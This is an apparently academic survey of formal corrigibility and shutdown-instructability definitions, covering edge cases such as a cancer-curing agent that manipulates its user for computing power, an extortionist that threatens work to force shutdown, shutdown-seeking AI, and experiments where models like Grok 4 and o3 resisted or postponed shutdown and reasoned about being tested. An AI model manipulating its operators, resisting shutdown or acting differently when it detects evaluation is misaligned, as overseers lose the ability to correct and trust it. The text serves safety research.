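Carey and Everitt's agent that cures cancer while manipulating its user into giving it more computing power can be fully shutdown instructable. Suppose the user gains 100 from the cure, loses 10 by lending the computing power, and gets all the power back if the agent stops. The agent stops when asked, so it is obedient. Continuing gives the user 90 and stopping gives them 0, so they have no need to ask it to stop and count as vigilant. Stopping does no harm, so the agent is cautious. It therefore meets all three conditions, whereas the manipulate-invert chatbot fails obedience.

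An honest agent would have given the user 100. The missing 10 doesn't count against the agent because the definition compares it only with a shutdown. With a cure worth 100, the agent could do any amount of harm up to 100 by manipulating the user and still pass, so a more useful agent can do more harm this way.

The agent fails caution if the computing power is gone for good and the cure isn't ready, because a shutdown then leaves the user with −10. It can pass only if a shutdown undoes the harm or if the benefits the agent has already delivered outweigh that harm.

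The informal criteria of 2015 exclude this agent because they forbid any attempt to manipulate the programmers. The five formal requirements do not exclude it, because they cover only manipulation that makes the button more or less likely to be pressed. Thornley's conditions have the same gap. Nayebi's assistant could manipulate its user with carefully chosen true statements. The workshop version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* argues that the impact measures discourage an assistant from accumulating options, but in this case the measures would have to include the assistant's computing power.

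### The agent that wants to be shut down

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose deliberately building an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down. Such an AI would press its off button at once if it could, so they put an obstacle in the way, such as a safe with a cryptographic lock. People would open the safe once the AI had completed enough tasks for them. If the AI became good enough at hacking to crack the lock itself, it would switch itself off, so the goal acts as a tripwire for a dangerous ability.

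*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) adds a secondary goal of being helpful, which the AI pursues if it can't shut itself down. The AI runs inside two nested sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), with the off switch between them. The designers make the outer sandbox as strong as possible and the inner one deliberately weak. For example, they could tell the AI the address of a public website that opens the inner sandbox when anyone visits it. An AI that gained unrestricted access to the web could then shut itself down immediately.

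#### The case for building it

Goldstein and Robinson argue that shutdown is much easier to define than human flourishing. Designers could define it as computing use falling below a threshold, and in training they could reward the AI for pressing a button. They also expect this goal to produce less extreme behaviour, because an AI that has shut down can't do anything more to make sure it has succeeded. By contrast, an AI that wants to make a thousand paperclips can never be quite certain it has succeeded, so it may keep counting them or making spares, using ever more resources.

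Conitzer points out that ordinary off switches require people to judge when an AI has become dangerous and then switch it off, even while they are profiting from it. Nobody has to watch a shutdown-seeking AI for the abilities its designers anticipated, because acquiring any one of them triggers the shutdown.

#### The case against

Soares and colleagues object that an agent that seeks shutdown may do deliberate harm to get its button pressed. Goldstein and Robinson see this as a fault in the obstacles between the AI and shutdown, which designers can correct once the AI is off. If an AI that should draw cute animals produces disturbing pictures instead, the designers could respond with a slow shutdown, reducing its computing power until it can do almost nothing but has not quite stopped. Misbehaving then becomes a worse route to shutdown than doing the work. This reply is persuasive for disturbing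 pictures but weaker for an AI that can do something irreversible, because the designers may not get a second attempt.

The AI could also have the wrong idea of what shutdown means. Goldstein and Robinson mention an AI that regards all its copies and similar versions as itself, and tries to destroy the world to make sure none of them survives. They also concede that the AI might resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal. Such an AI would accept being switched off but not being corrected, so they present their proposal as an approach to safety that doesn't require corrigibility.

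Conitzer lists assumptions under which developers would never create a dangerous AI:

1. For every dangerous set of abilities, some lower level of ability is already enough to escape the inner sandbox.
2. Before reaching the dangerous level, developers test an AI whose abilities lie between the two.
3. That AI escapes the inner sandbox and presses the button at once.
4. The developers then stop building stronger AIs.

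The conclusion follows directly from the assumptions, but Conitzer calls them rather strong. The first requires designers to anticipate every dangerous ability, and the second rules out sudden jumps in ability. The fourth may be the hardest to guarantee, because developers could strengthen the inner sandbox and start again. A shutdown could also cause harm if an AI worked well for years, people came to depend on it, and it then found a way out and switched itself off. Conitzer therefore recommends barriers that an AI either gets past at once or never gets past.

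#### Should a definition forbid it?

The third of the 2015 requirements and Thornley's second condition both rule out a shutdown-seeking agent. Thorstad drops the ban on causing a shutdown request, so the agent satisfies that definition if it does its work competently in the meantime. The agent can also satisfy shutdown instructability. For example, it might do work worth 2 to the operator, who then lets it stop. It qualifies because it is obedient, nobody needed to stop it sooner, and stopping did no harm.

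An extortionist also satisfies the same definition. Suppose the agent announces that it will ruin work worth 3 unless the operator switches it off, and the operator gives in. The agent shuts down when asked, so it is obedient. The operator asked for the shutdown, so they are vigilant. No harm has occurred by the time the agent stops, so it is cautious. The operator ends up with 0, as they would with the agent that is always off. The definition excludes the extortionist only if it starts to carry out the threat, because the damage would remain after the shutdown, or if the operator refuses to give in and is therefore not vigilant.

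A narrower ban would separate these cases better than keeping or dropping the present one. It could allow an agent to tell people truthfully why they should switch it off, but forbid it to create the reason. This would permit Thorstad's agent, which encourages its own shutdown because its actions would lead to catastrophe, and rule out the extortionist. If the ban covered incentives as well as conduct, it would also rule out a shutdown-seeking AI, since only the obstacles stop such an AI from creating a reason whenever that is the easiest way to get shut down.

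### Which agents pass

The table gives the verdicts for all five. "Yes" means that the definition admits the agent.

| Agent | The five requirements of 2015 | Thornley's conditions | Shutdown instructability | Nayebi's utilities, single round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always off | No | No, if its goal requires it to run | Yes, if being off does no harm | No |
| Silent | Yes, unless it gains by avoiding a shutdown request | Yes, unless it is trying to avoid a shutdown request | Yes, if agreeing is right on what the user can see | Yes |
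| Indispensable | Yes, if the dependence is a side effect | Yes, if the dependence is a side effect | No | Yes, unless an impact measure covers dependence |
| Cures and manipulates | Yes | Yes | Yes, if a shutdown does no harm | Yes, if it says nothing false and no impact measure covers its computing power |
| Seeks shutdown | No | No, but yes without the ban on causing a press | Yes, if it does no damage first | No |

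No column excludes all five. Combining the definitions would exclude more, but the agent that cures and manipulates can pass every one of them.

### Does a usefulness clause help?

An always-off agent satisfies shutdown instructability because the definition doesn't require an agent to do anything. The obvious repair is to require usefulness too, but if designers do this by simply adding a task reward to the reward for stopping on request, the original incentive to resist shutdown can return.

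Carey and Everitt's algorithm avoids this by optimising the task only among shutdown instructable policies. But the task reward still influences which of those policies it chooses, and they include policies that qualify only because of a gap in the definition.

In the earlier example where only the chatbot knows which users a conversation will harm, a chatbot that tells them and one that keeps quiet are both shutdown instructable. An algorithm whose task is to continue as many conversations as possible selects the quiet one, although users do better on average if the chatbot tells them. Likewise, if extra computing power speeds up work on a cure, the algorithm selects the manipulative agent over the honest one. The clause therefore removes a useless agent but makes two harmful ones more likely. Using the human's own utility as the task would correct both choices, but the designers would have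 to know that utility.

Designers could also apply a minimum standard to the finished agent, such as requiring the human's expected utility to be at least 1/4. The always-off chatbot scores 0 and fails, while the respect-obey chatbot scores 1/2 and passes. The standard doesn't reward the agent for staying on, as long as the designers don't also train on it. If a user never asks the chatbot to stop and the chatbot can't discover what the user wants, no instructable policy meets the standard, which is a reason not to give that user the chatbot.

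Designers could also use Cullen and colleagues' measure, which ignores how long the agent runs. Thorstad sets out the formula:

usefulness = Σ_l P(length l) × (coins expected at length l ÷ most coins possible at length l).

Suppose the short game offers 1 coin and the long game 1,000. On the relative measure, an agent that always plays the short game and takes its coin scores 1, the highest possible, and so does one that always plays the long game and takes all 1,000. Counting coins would distinguish them, but it would also reward the agent for extending the game, the incentive that the training was meant to remove. A separate reward for choosing lengths at random excludes the agent that always plays the short game, but the agent it favours averages only 500.5 coins. Designers could therefore train on the relative measure and use the coin count only to decide whether the finished agent is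 worth having.

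## Where do the definitions depart from the ordinary idea?

A definition that excluded every degenerate agent could still differ from what people mean by corrigibility, which concerns an agent's aims as well as the results of its actions. People also apply the idea when nobody has decided what counts as a shutdown or who may ask for one.

### Trying to manipulate

Unlike the informal criteria of 2015, shutdown instructability does not ban attempts to manipulate. Carey and Everitt think that formalising such a ban directly would probably require a formal account of intention.

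Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define what it means to intend to affect an outcome. An agent intended to affect an outcome of its action if another action would have been at least as good as the one it took, by the agent's own utility, had that outcome been guaranteed whatever the agent did. Sometimes this condition holds only when several outcomes are guaranteed together. The agent then intended to affect all of them, provided that no smaller group would have been enough.

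A chatbot can plead with departing users or keep quiet. Nine in ten users stay if it pleads and half stay if it doesn't, but the plea irritates them, which shortens the conversation from ten minutes to nine. Pleading therefore brings 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 further minutes on average and keeping quiet brings 0.5 × 10 = 5, so the chatbot pleads. If nine in ten users would stay whatever it did, keeping quiet would bring 0.9 × 10 = 9 minutes and the chatbot would drop the plea, so it intended to affect whether users stay. If users were going to be irritated anyway, keeping quiet would bring only 0.5 × 9 = 4.5 minutes and the chatbot would still plead, so the irritation is a side effect.

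This account can distinguish between agents that behave identically, which a behavioural definition can't do. A second chatbot might make the same plea because its training rewarded emotional language. It would plead even with users who were certain to stay, so it doesn't intend to keep them.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add that an intended outcome must be the best one the agent thinks possible. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) give a counterexample in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. A recommender system shows addictive videos to keep people watching. Sometimes a viewer falls asleep with the app on, which is even better for the recommender, though it can't make this happen. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the recommender intends people to watch only in the cases where they fall asleep. Ward and colleagues instead ask in which circumstances the outcome would have to be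 guaranteed before the agent lost its reason to act. Under their definition, the recommender intends people to watch only in the cases where its videos are what keeps them watching.

The definition depends on what the agent believes its action will do, so a plea that fails can still be an attempt to manipulate. But if a chatbot searches for an effective plea, finds none and makes no plea, the search counts as an attempt only if searching is an action in the formal model.

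A ban on intended manipulation would also miss harmful side effects, even those the agent foresees. In an example from Ward and colleagues, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He doesn't intend to destroy it, because he would start the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. Similarly, the agent that defeats both kinds of indifference manipulates its operator for a small bonus and would do so even if the operator's requests stayed the same, so it doesn't intend to affect those requests. The intention test therefore allows this agent, which vigilance excludes, so neither approach can replace the other.

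Judgements of intention also depend on how the person judging models the situation. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop. The bystander intends to hit the man but not to kill him if the model has separate variables for the collision and the death, but intends his death if a single variable covers both. Two overseers could disagree in the same way about whether a chatbot meant to deceive a user or only to reassure them.

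There is also no agreed idea of manipulation to formalise. One influential view is that manipulation is hidden influence. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) objects that this criterion is both too broad and too narrow. If influence counts as hidden whenever people don't know how it arose, then any influence from unlabelled AI-generated text is manipulation. The criterion also misses manipulation that isn't hidden, such as a chatbot openly trying to make its user feel guilty for leaving.

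Behaviour is easier to test than intention. A tester can check obedience by sending a request and seeing whether the agent stops, but checking intention directly requires knowing the agent's beliefs and utility function. Ward and colleagues propose a substitute test: guarantee the outcome and see whether the agent changes what it does. They prove that this test agrees with their original definition if the agent acts optimally whenever an outcome is guaranteed in this way and breaks ties in a particular way.

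Ward and colleagues tried the substitute test on GPT-4. When told to make a user say "banana", GPT-4 stopped hinting once the user had said it but kept hinting when the user said "apple", which fits the definition. GPT-4 also translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. On a literal reading of the test, GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest that naming the explosive may instead have helped GPT-4 recognise the text, or made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Telling a model that an outcome is already guaranteed may therefore change its behaviour for reasons other than its intentions.

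### Knowing what people value

Vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility function, which designers could maximise directly if they knew it. Carey and Everitt point out that their own algorithm has this problem. Corrigibility was meant to protect people from errors in an agent's utility function, so a method that needs the correct function as an input isn't a satisfactory solution. They add that instructability could still help if the human's values change.

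Carey and Everitt reply that the definition gives a precise target for methods that use less knowledge. Designers can promote caution by penalising large or irreversible effects, without knowing exactly what the human values. They can promote vigilance by removing an agent's incentive to lie or by detecting lies with interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings. Carey and Everitt expect some of these methods to fall short because the definition requires vigilance with probability one, and they leave open when a method comes close enough.

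A rough estimate of the human's utility can be enough for vigilance, because a human can request more shutdowns than they need and still be vigilant. Suppose a user can estimate how much better continuing is than stopping, with an error of at most 2. If they request a shutdown whenever the estimate is below 2, they never miss one they need, but they will sometimes stop an agent when continuing would have been almost 4 better. This works only if the error is reliably within 2. An estimate that leaves out something important, such as a colleague's photographs on a disk, could be wrong by any amount.

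The difficulty remains even if the definition leaves out human values. Obedience, Thornley's neutrality and Hudson's corrigible goals are defined without reference to the human's utility, and none of them implies that the human does well. Proving something about the human's utility requires a premise about it, as in Nayebi's proof of net benefit.

### What counts as shutting down

Obedience doesn't depend on human values, but Carey and Everitt point out that the agent has to understand what shutdown is, and their model doesn't define it. Suppose switching off a system that runs a power grid causes a blackout that does 100 units of harm, while handing control to human operators takes an hour and does no harm itself. The handover is better if the system is working properly, but if a fault is doing 3 units of harm a minute, 180 units accumulate during the handover and the blackout is less harmful.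 Whichever event S = 0 stands for will be the wrong one in some emergencies, so the operators need a separate request for each.

*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) describes an agent that is painting its principal's car when the principal tells it to shut down. The agent starts to put the brushes away and asks whether to stop immediately or clear up the paint first. Most people would probably call this helpful. But if S = 0 means stopping at once, the agent has disobeyed by asking. If the definition allows ten minutes, the agent may ask, but an agent that wants to finish the job could also spend those ten minutes painting.

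Carey and Everitt's other difficult case is an agent that has outsourced its work. An obedient agent must stop the agents it has created, but it may have hired another company's agent to order parts. If the hired agent counts as one of its creations, obedience may be impossible because the first agent can't switch it off. If it doesn't count, an agent can keep its project going through a shutdown by hiring agents instead of creating them. Cancelling the order might be a reasonable compromise, but the definition of S would have to include it.

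"Off" can also be temporary or permanent. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) distinguish reversible suspension, which stores a system's weights and state, from permanent deletion. They argue that even if some future AI systems had rights as persons, the law would allow suspension in almost every situation relevant to safety, while deletion might be harder to justify. The distinction matters for corrigibility too, because an agent may accept one and resist the other. Heitzig and Potham's robot usually disabled only the button that would destroy it, so it is obedient if S = 0 means a pause, but not if it means destruction.

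### When the principal has died

In *0. CAST*, Max Harms considers an agent that sees its principal die, leaving the principal unable to request a shutdown. Harms says the agent should write a note explaining that it no longer has a principal, finish any order it is already carrying out, and shut down. If the principal had named a successor, the agent should defer to the successor instead.

In *Should Corrigibility Edge Cases Provoke Shutdown?*, Harms (2026) has changed his mind and now thinks the agent should become passive, meaning it stops acting on the outside world but keeps observing and thinking. His basic reason is that the agent may be mistaken about the death, and people can correct the mistake more easily if the agent is still listening. He compares this case to that of an agent that believes, when first turned on, that its designers left an important part of corrigibility unspecified.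 He also reports that not everyone agrees with him.

Remaining passive has its own risks. If the agent is faulty, there may be nobody left with the authority to switch it off. People also have to rely on its judgement about which actions affect the outside world, such as whether a message asking if the principal is really dead counts as one.

Once the principal is dead and can't request anything, an agent satisfies shutdown instructability only if it never needs stopping. An agent that has shut down can meet this condition, as can one that only listens. If shutting down means ceasing to influence the world, as Carey and Everitt suggest it ideally should, the agent that only listens may even count as already shut down.

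### More requests and more people

Carey and Everitt treat a long interaction as a series of single requests. This is reasonable for stating the conditions, but small failure rates add up. An agent with a 1 in 1,000 chance of ignoring each request, independently of the others, has a 63% chance of ignoring at least one of 1,000 requests. People can also change their minds, and agents can plan for later rounds, as in the 100-round game from *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*.

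Shutdown is easy to analyse because a human who unnecessarily stops a cautious agent still gets at least the neutral level on average. The definition can therefore let a vigilant human ask for shutdown too often. Other corrections, such as changing the agent's goal, lack this guarantee. Somebody who replaces a goal worth 5 with a faulty one worth −5 loses 10 because the agent obeyed. The theorem in *Corrigibility Transformation* covers such updates but doesn't prevent this loss.

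Most of the models also have only one human. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) observes that an agent usually serves several principals, such as its developer, the organisation that deploys it and its user, and that their interests may conflict. Whose interests come first is partly a question of governance, so it can't be settled by a definition of obedience alone.

A simple rule for shutdown is that the agent stops if anybody asks. Suppose a shutdown is worth 0 to each person, and each asks for one whenever continuing would be worse for them. The argument for net benefit then applies to each person separately, so nobody ends up below 0 on average. But if twenty people each want a shutdown a tenth of the time, independently of one another, the agent runs only 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of the time. The rule doesn't work for changes of goal, because people may ask for conflicting goals and the agent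 can't adopt them all. If everybody could veto changes, the present goal would stay in place even if it needed correcting.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* also distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, even a malicious one. Legitimacy can be hard to judge. *Hard cases for AI behavioural design* (Davidson, 2026) lists compromised human authority and slow or unclear chains of command among the ways that deference can break down. A variable that records only "stop" or "continue" does not show whether the instruction is legitimate. Thorstad leaves room for legitimacy by requiring shutdown only in specified circumstances, but those circumstances still have to be defined.

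### Should a formal property have the same name?

In 2021, Alexander Turner and Koen Holtman argued online about whether authors should call a formal property "corrigibility". In the abstract of his paper on the car factory, Holtman had described a safety layer that adds corrigibility to arbitrarily advanced agents. Turner, who had read about six pages, objected that Holtman called an agent corrigible when he meant that it had a formal property which might correspond to corrigible behaviour in certain situations. Turner thought readers would take the abstract as a promise about how real systems behave in use. In his own work on power-seeking, Turner writes the formal quantity as "POWER", in capitals, to distinguish it from the ordinary word.

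Holtman agreed that Turner's description of the paper was broadly correct, but saw nothing wrong with giving an ordinary word a defined sense. Mathematical writers commonly use a word in both senses and trust readers not to confuse them. The paper defined six properties, five of them from the 2015 paper, and proved them under stated conditions. Holtman had assumed in 2019 that readers would connect "corrigibility" with the 2015 list. Later that year it became clear that people used the word in many different ways, and Holtman has since tried to avoid it in technical papers.

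The dispute was also about what the mathematics should capture. To Turner, corrigibility suggests a way of thinking in which an agent has no incentive to control people and defers to them because it knows its motives may be flawed. Holtman didn't know how to formalise this humility, so he used indifference instead and aimed for a low risk of failure rather than a perfect guarantee. That is a fair aim for an engineer, but a reader who sees only the word "corrigible" will probably expect something closer to Turner's idea, including an agent that repairs its own off switch.

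Turner also asked how an agent could distinguish a person pressing the button from a rock falling on it. Holtman's agent stops after any press, because Holtman didn't trust a learned system to recognise people reliably in every emergency. Under the ordinary idea of corrigibility, stopping for a rock is a mistake, because a rock has no authority over the agent. The mistake might halt production for an afternoon in a car factory, but it could cause a blackout if the agent runs a power grid.

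## How could a real system be checked against a definition?

To check whether a real system is corrigible, one can prove properties of its program or send it requests and see what it does. A proof can cover requests that nobody will ever make, but it applies to a mathematical description of the system, which may leave out faults such as a loose wire. Testing examines the system itself, but only in the situations the testers try.

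### Why no checker works for every agent

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every computer program, whether it will eventually halt or run forever. Nayebi uses this result in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* to show that no procedure can tell, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The argument has four steps:

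1. Take any program P.
2. Build an agent that runs P one step at a time and does nothing else unless P halts. If P halts, the agent disables its off switch.
3. This agent violates corrigibility if P halts, and only then.
4. A procedure that always gave the right verdict on such agents would also reveal whether any program halts, which Turing proved impossible.

For example, P could search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and halt if it finds one. Certifying the agent would then require proving Goldbach's conjecture, which says that no such number exists. Nayebi is concerned with an agent whose values an attacker has overwritten, since the attacker could have turned it into almost any program.

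The theorem rules out a single procedure that can check every agent, but people can still prove that a particular agent is safe. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) concludes that designers should build systems from parts with proved properties instead of trying to verify an arbitrary system afterwards. In one of the paper's designs, a filter checks each output of a model and, if the output fails, substitutes an acceptable default.

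A similar design allows a proof of obedience. Suppose a program reads a stop signal before each action and ends if the signal is on. Otherwise it gives a neural network a limited time to choose and carry out the next action. If the network can't alter this program, the program ends within one action of the signal whatever the network computes, so nobody has to understand the network. The proof covers every possible request, as obedience requires, but it shows only that this program stops. If the network has already started a copy of itself on another computer, the agent has not shut down under the definition.

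Real computers have finite memory, so one could in principle check a system by trying every case, but there can be far too many to try in practice. A network that reads 100 characters of 8 bits each has 2⁸⁰⁰ possible inputs, more than 10²⁴⁰.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that one can check a fixed, finite system, though often not in a practical amount of time. He argues that no algorithm can decide, for every system, whether a certified property will still hold after the system next modifies itself. He concludes that lasting certificates are possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped evolving. This seems too strong, because we can still prove that particular changes are safe. The agent with the stop signal could replace its neural network every day without affecting the proof, as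 long as the rest of the program stayed the same.

### Certifying a limited number of steps

Nayebi avoids the impossibility by checking only a fixed number of steps. A verifier can simulate the agent for that long and see whether it violates corrigibility, though a check of 10,000 steps would miss an agent that disables its off switch at step 10,001. Nayebi argues that a randomised algorithm can run the check efficiently, and that the verifier can add noise to the results so that a company need not reveal its model or its users' data.

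The certificate also falls short of its intended guarantee that the probability of a violation within the chosen period is exactly zero. The verifier in the proof runs the simulation many times, scores each run 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, adds the noise, and classifies the agent as safe if the average is below 1/4. An agent that violates corrigibility in one run out of ten averages about 0.1, so it passes. With enough runs, the method can distinguish agents that never violate corrigibility from those that usually do, but it can't establish a probability of zero if chance plays a part. The method also needs a simulation of the agent's surroundings, including the people in them.

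Nayebi sees three practical options: restrict agents to a class that a procedure can check, accept statistical guarantees, or rely on several layers of incentives, detection and response. Melo and colleagues favour the first, while Nayebi combines the other two.

### What a series of obeyed requests can establish

Suppose an agent fails to obey each request with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it obeys all of n requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, the chance that it obeys 300 requests is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. Testers who see no failures in 300 requests can say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. In general, if there are no failures in n requests, the upper limit is about 3/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the same rule in medicine, where it gives an upper limit on the risk of a side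 effect that nobody in a drug trial experienced. It also warns that the absence of a side effect from a trial doesn't mean the drug never causes it.

The number of successes needed depends on how much harm a failure could do. Under the bound εK given earlier, where K is the largest loss one failure can cause the human, keeping the expected loss below 0.1 requires about 3,000 successes in a row if K is 100, and about 30 million if K is a million. A single genuine failure refutes full obedience, which no number of successes can establish because it requires a probability of one.

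These limits apply only to situations like those in the test. Biyani and colleagues sent Grok 4.6 300 unsigned requests to stop during tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, and recorded no failures. On Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, the model failed to comply with 7.3% of requests that used the same six wordings. Even for SWE-bench, the limit of 1% may be too low, because the 300 requests came from only 50 tasks. If the model's response depended entirely on the task, the requests would amount to 50 independent trials, and the limit would be about 6%.

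### A mathematics task with a shutdown notice

Thorstad reviews an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models worked through a series of mathematics problems, running a command to fetch each one. Partway through, the models saw a notice that the next use of the command would run a script to shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three models that resisted in about nine runs out of ten, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and Grok 4, were also the most capable.

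Clearer instructions reduced the resistance more in some models than in others. Telling the models to comply brought it down to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When the instructions added that the models should comply even if this interrupted their task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs. When they said that shutdown took priority over any other instruction, Grok 4 resisted in 2% of runs. Thorstad notes that this was one study of one task, in which no model could do serious harm, and that most of the remaining resistance came from a single model.

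Rajamanoharan and Nanda replied in 2025 with Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, which reports similar experiments on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted anything other than immediately running the command as a failure, including attempts to save work first. Each row of the table covers 1,000 runs:

| Situation | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
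| Instruction to comply if a shutdown notice appears | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes precedence, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace Gemini | 100% |
| Shutdown only after Gemini has finished the task | 100% |

With the clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in every one of 500 runs. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that conflicting instructions explain the resistance better than a drive to survive. They don't rule out a mild preference for survival or claim that their wording would work elsewhere. A thousand runs without a failure imply a failure rate of at most about 0.3%, but only for these instructions and this task.

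A commenter on the post objected that the models may still have reasoned that shutdown would interfere with their goal, and obeyed only because they gave explicit instructions more weight. If so, the incentive to resist remains and could affect behaviour that no instruction covers. The research team replied that such reasoning about one assigned task is not evidence of a general tendency towards self-preservation. This disagreement matters for definitions based on incentives but not for those based on obedience, because a confused agent can disobey as easily as a determined one. But the version with no advance instruction hardly tests obedience, because a notice that a command will cause a shutdown is not clearly a request to shut down.

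### Requests inserted into recorded work

The models in these experiments date from 2025. In October 2026, Biyani and colleagues tested newer models with ShutdownMod, their method of inserting requests to stop into recorded work. For this test, they inserted the requests at random points. Because the experimenters decide when a request arrives, the test comes close to the intervention do(H = 0). Observing the requests that users happen to make would test only the weaker condition that an agent obeys actual requests.

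The results depend heavily on the model, the wording and the timing. When models could check the request's signature, GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 failed at most 0.3% of the time on any set of tasks, while Qwen 3.8 27B failed 11.7% of the time on Terminal-Bench 2. In recorded sessions with developers, Qwen failed to comply with 18.2% of plain requests to stop, but when the request said the task had been cancelled, the failure rate for all seven models together was 0.3%. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek V4 Pro's failure rate rose from 1.6% near the start of the recordings to 6.1% near the end. Qwen's rate on Terminal-Bench 2 fell from 21.6% to 2.9%, mainly because it dismissed fewer of the later requests as suspicious.

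Scoring can also distort the results. In 18.5% of the developer-session failures that the experimenters classified by reason, the model agreed to stop but used the command for postponing. A response also counts as a success when the model chooses to terminate, even though no running process ends. In Carey and Everitt's terms, ShutdownMod measures the agent's decision D₂ but not the shutdown S. In the developer sessions, a different model may have made the recording, so the earlier decisions D₁ may not be those of the agent being tested.

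### What the tests leave out

| Test | Obedience | Interference with the switch | Vigilance | Caution | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schlatter and colleagues | Partly | Yes | No | No | No |
| Google DeepMind | Partly | Yes | No | No | Indirectly, by varying the instructions |
| ShutdownMod | Yes, for the agent's response | No | No | No | No, only the reasons it gives |

An agent that manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown would get a perfect score on ShutdownMod, as Biyani and colleagues acknowledge. To rule this out, testers would have to measure vigilance, which requires studying real people and assessing how well they do. They could switch the agent off for a randomly chosen group of users and compare them with similar users who kept it. If people in a certain kind of conversation did better with the agent off, but those who kept it rarely asked it to stop,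 the agent would not have ensured vigilance. The experiments on companion apps come closer to measuring vigilance than the shutdown tests do, because they measured whether emotional tactics kept people talking, though not whether those people would have been better off leaving.

The same experiment could test for caution, which depends on the average utility of people whose agent has been switched off. Suppose 400 such users have an average utility of 0.5, with a standard deviation of 10. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 1.5, so the result doesn't settle whether the agent is cautious. With 40,000 users and the same average and standard deviation, the interval would run from about 0.4 to 0.6. But nobody should run this experiment on an agent that controls a power grid, because the experiment itself could cause the disaster that caution is meant to rule out.

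### When a model recognises the test

All these estimates assume that an agent responds to a test as it would to a real request. A policy that obeys only when the situation looks like a test would pass any number of recognisable tests without showing how it behaves elsewhere.

Biyani and colleagues asked two other language models to estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The estimates averaged 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench 2, but 0.79 for the developer sessions, close to the 0.81 for transcripts of real use. The developer sessions had averaged 0.43 before the shutdown request, so the request made them look much more like tests. These estimates don't show whether the tested models noticed they were being tested or changed their behaviour.

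Recognising a test doesn't necessarily make a model look safer. When Gemini was not told in advance to comply with shutdown, a third of the runs where it failed to comply included written reasoning about whether the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. When it was told to comply, it failed in fewer runs, but 89% of those failures included such reasoning. Some of these failures might not occur in real use, where a shutdown notice is less likely to look like part of a puzzle.
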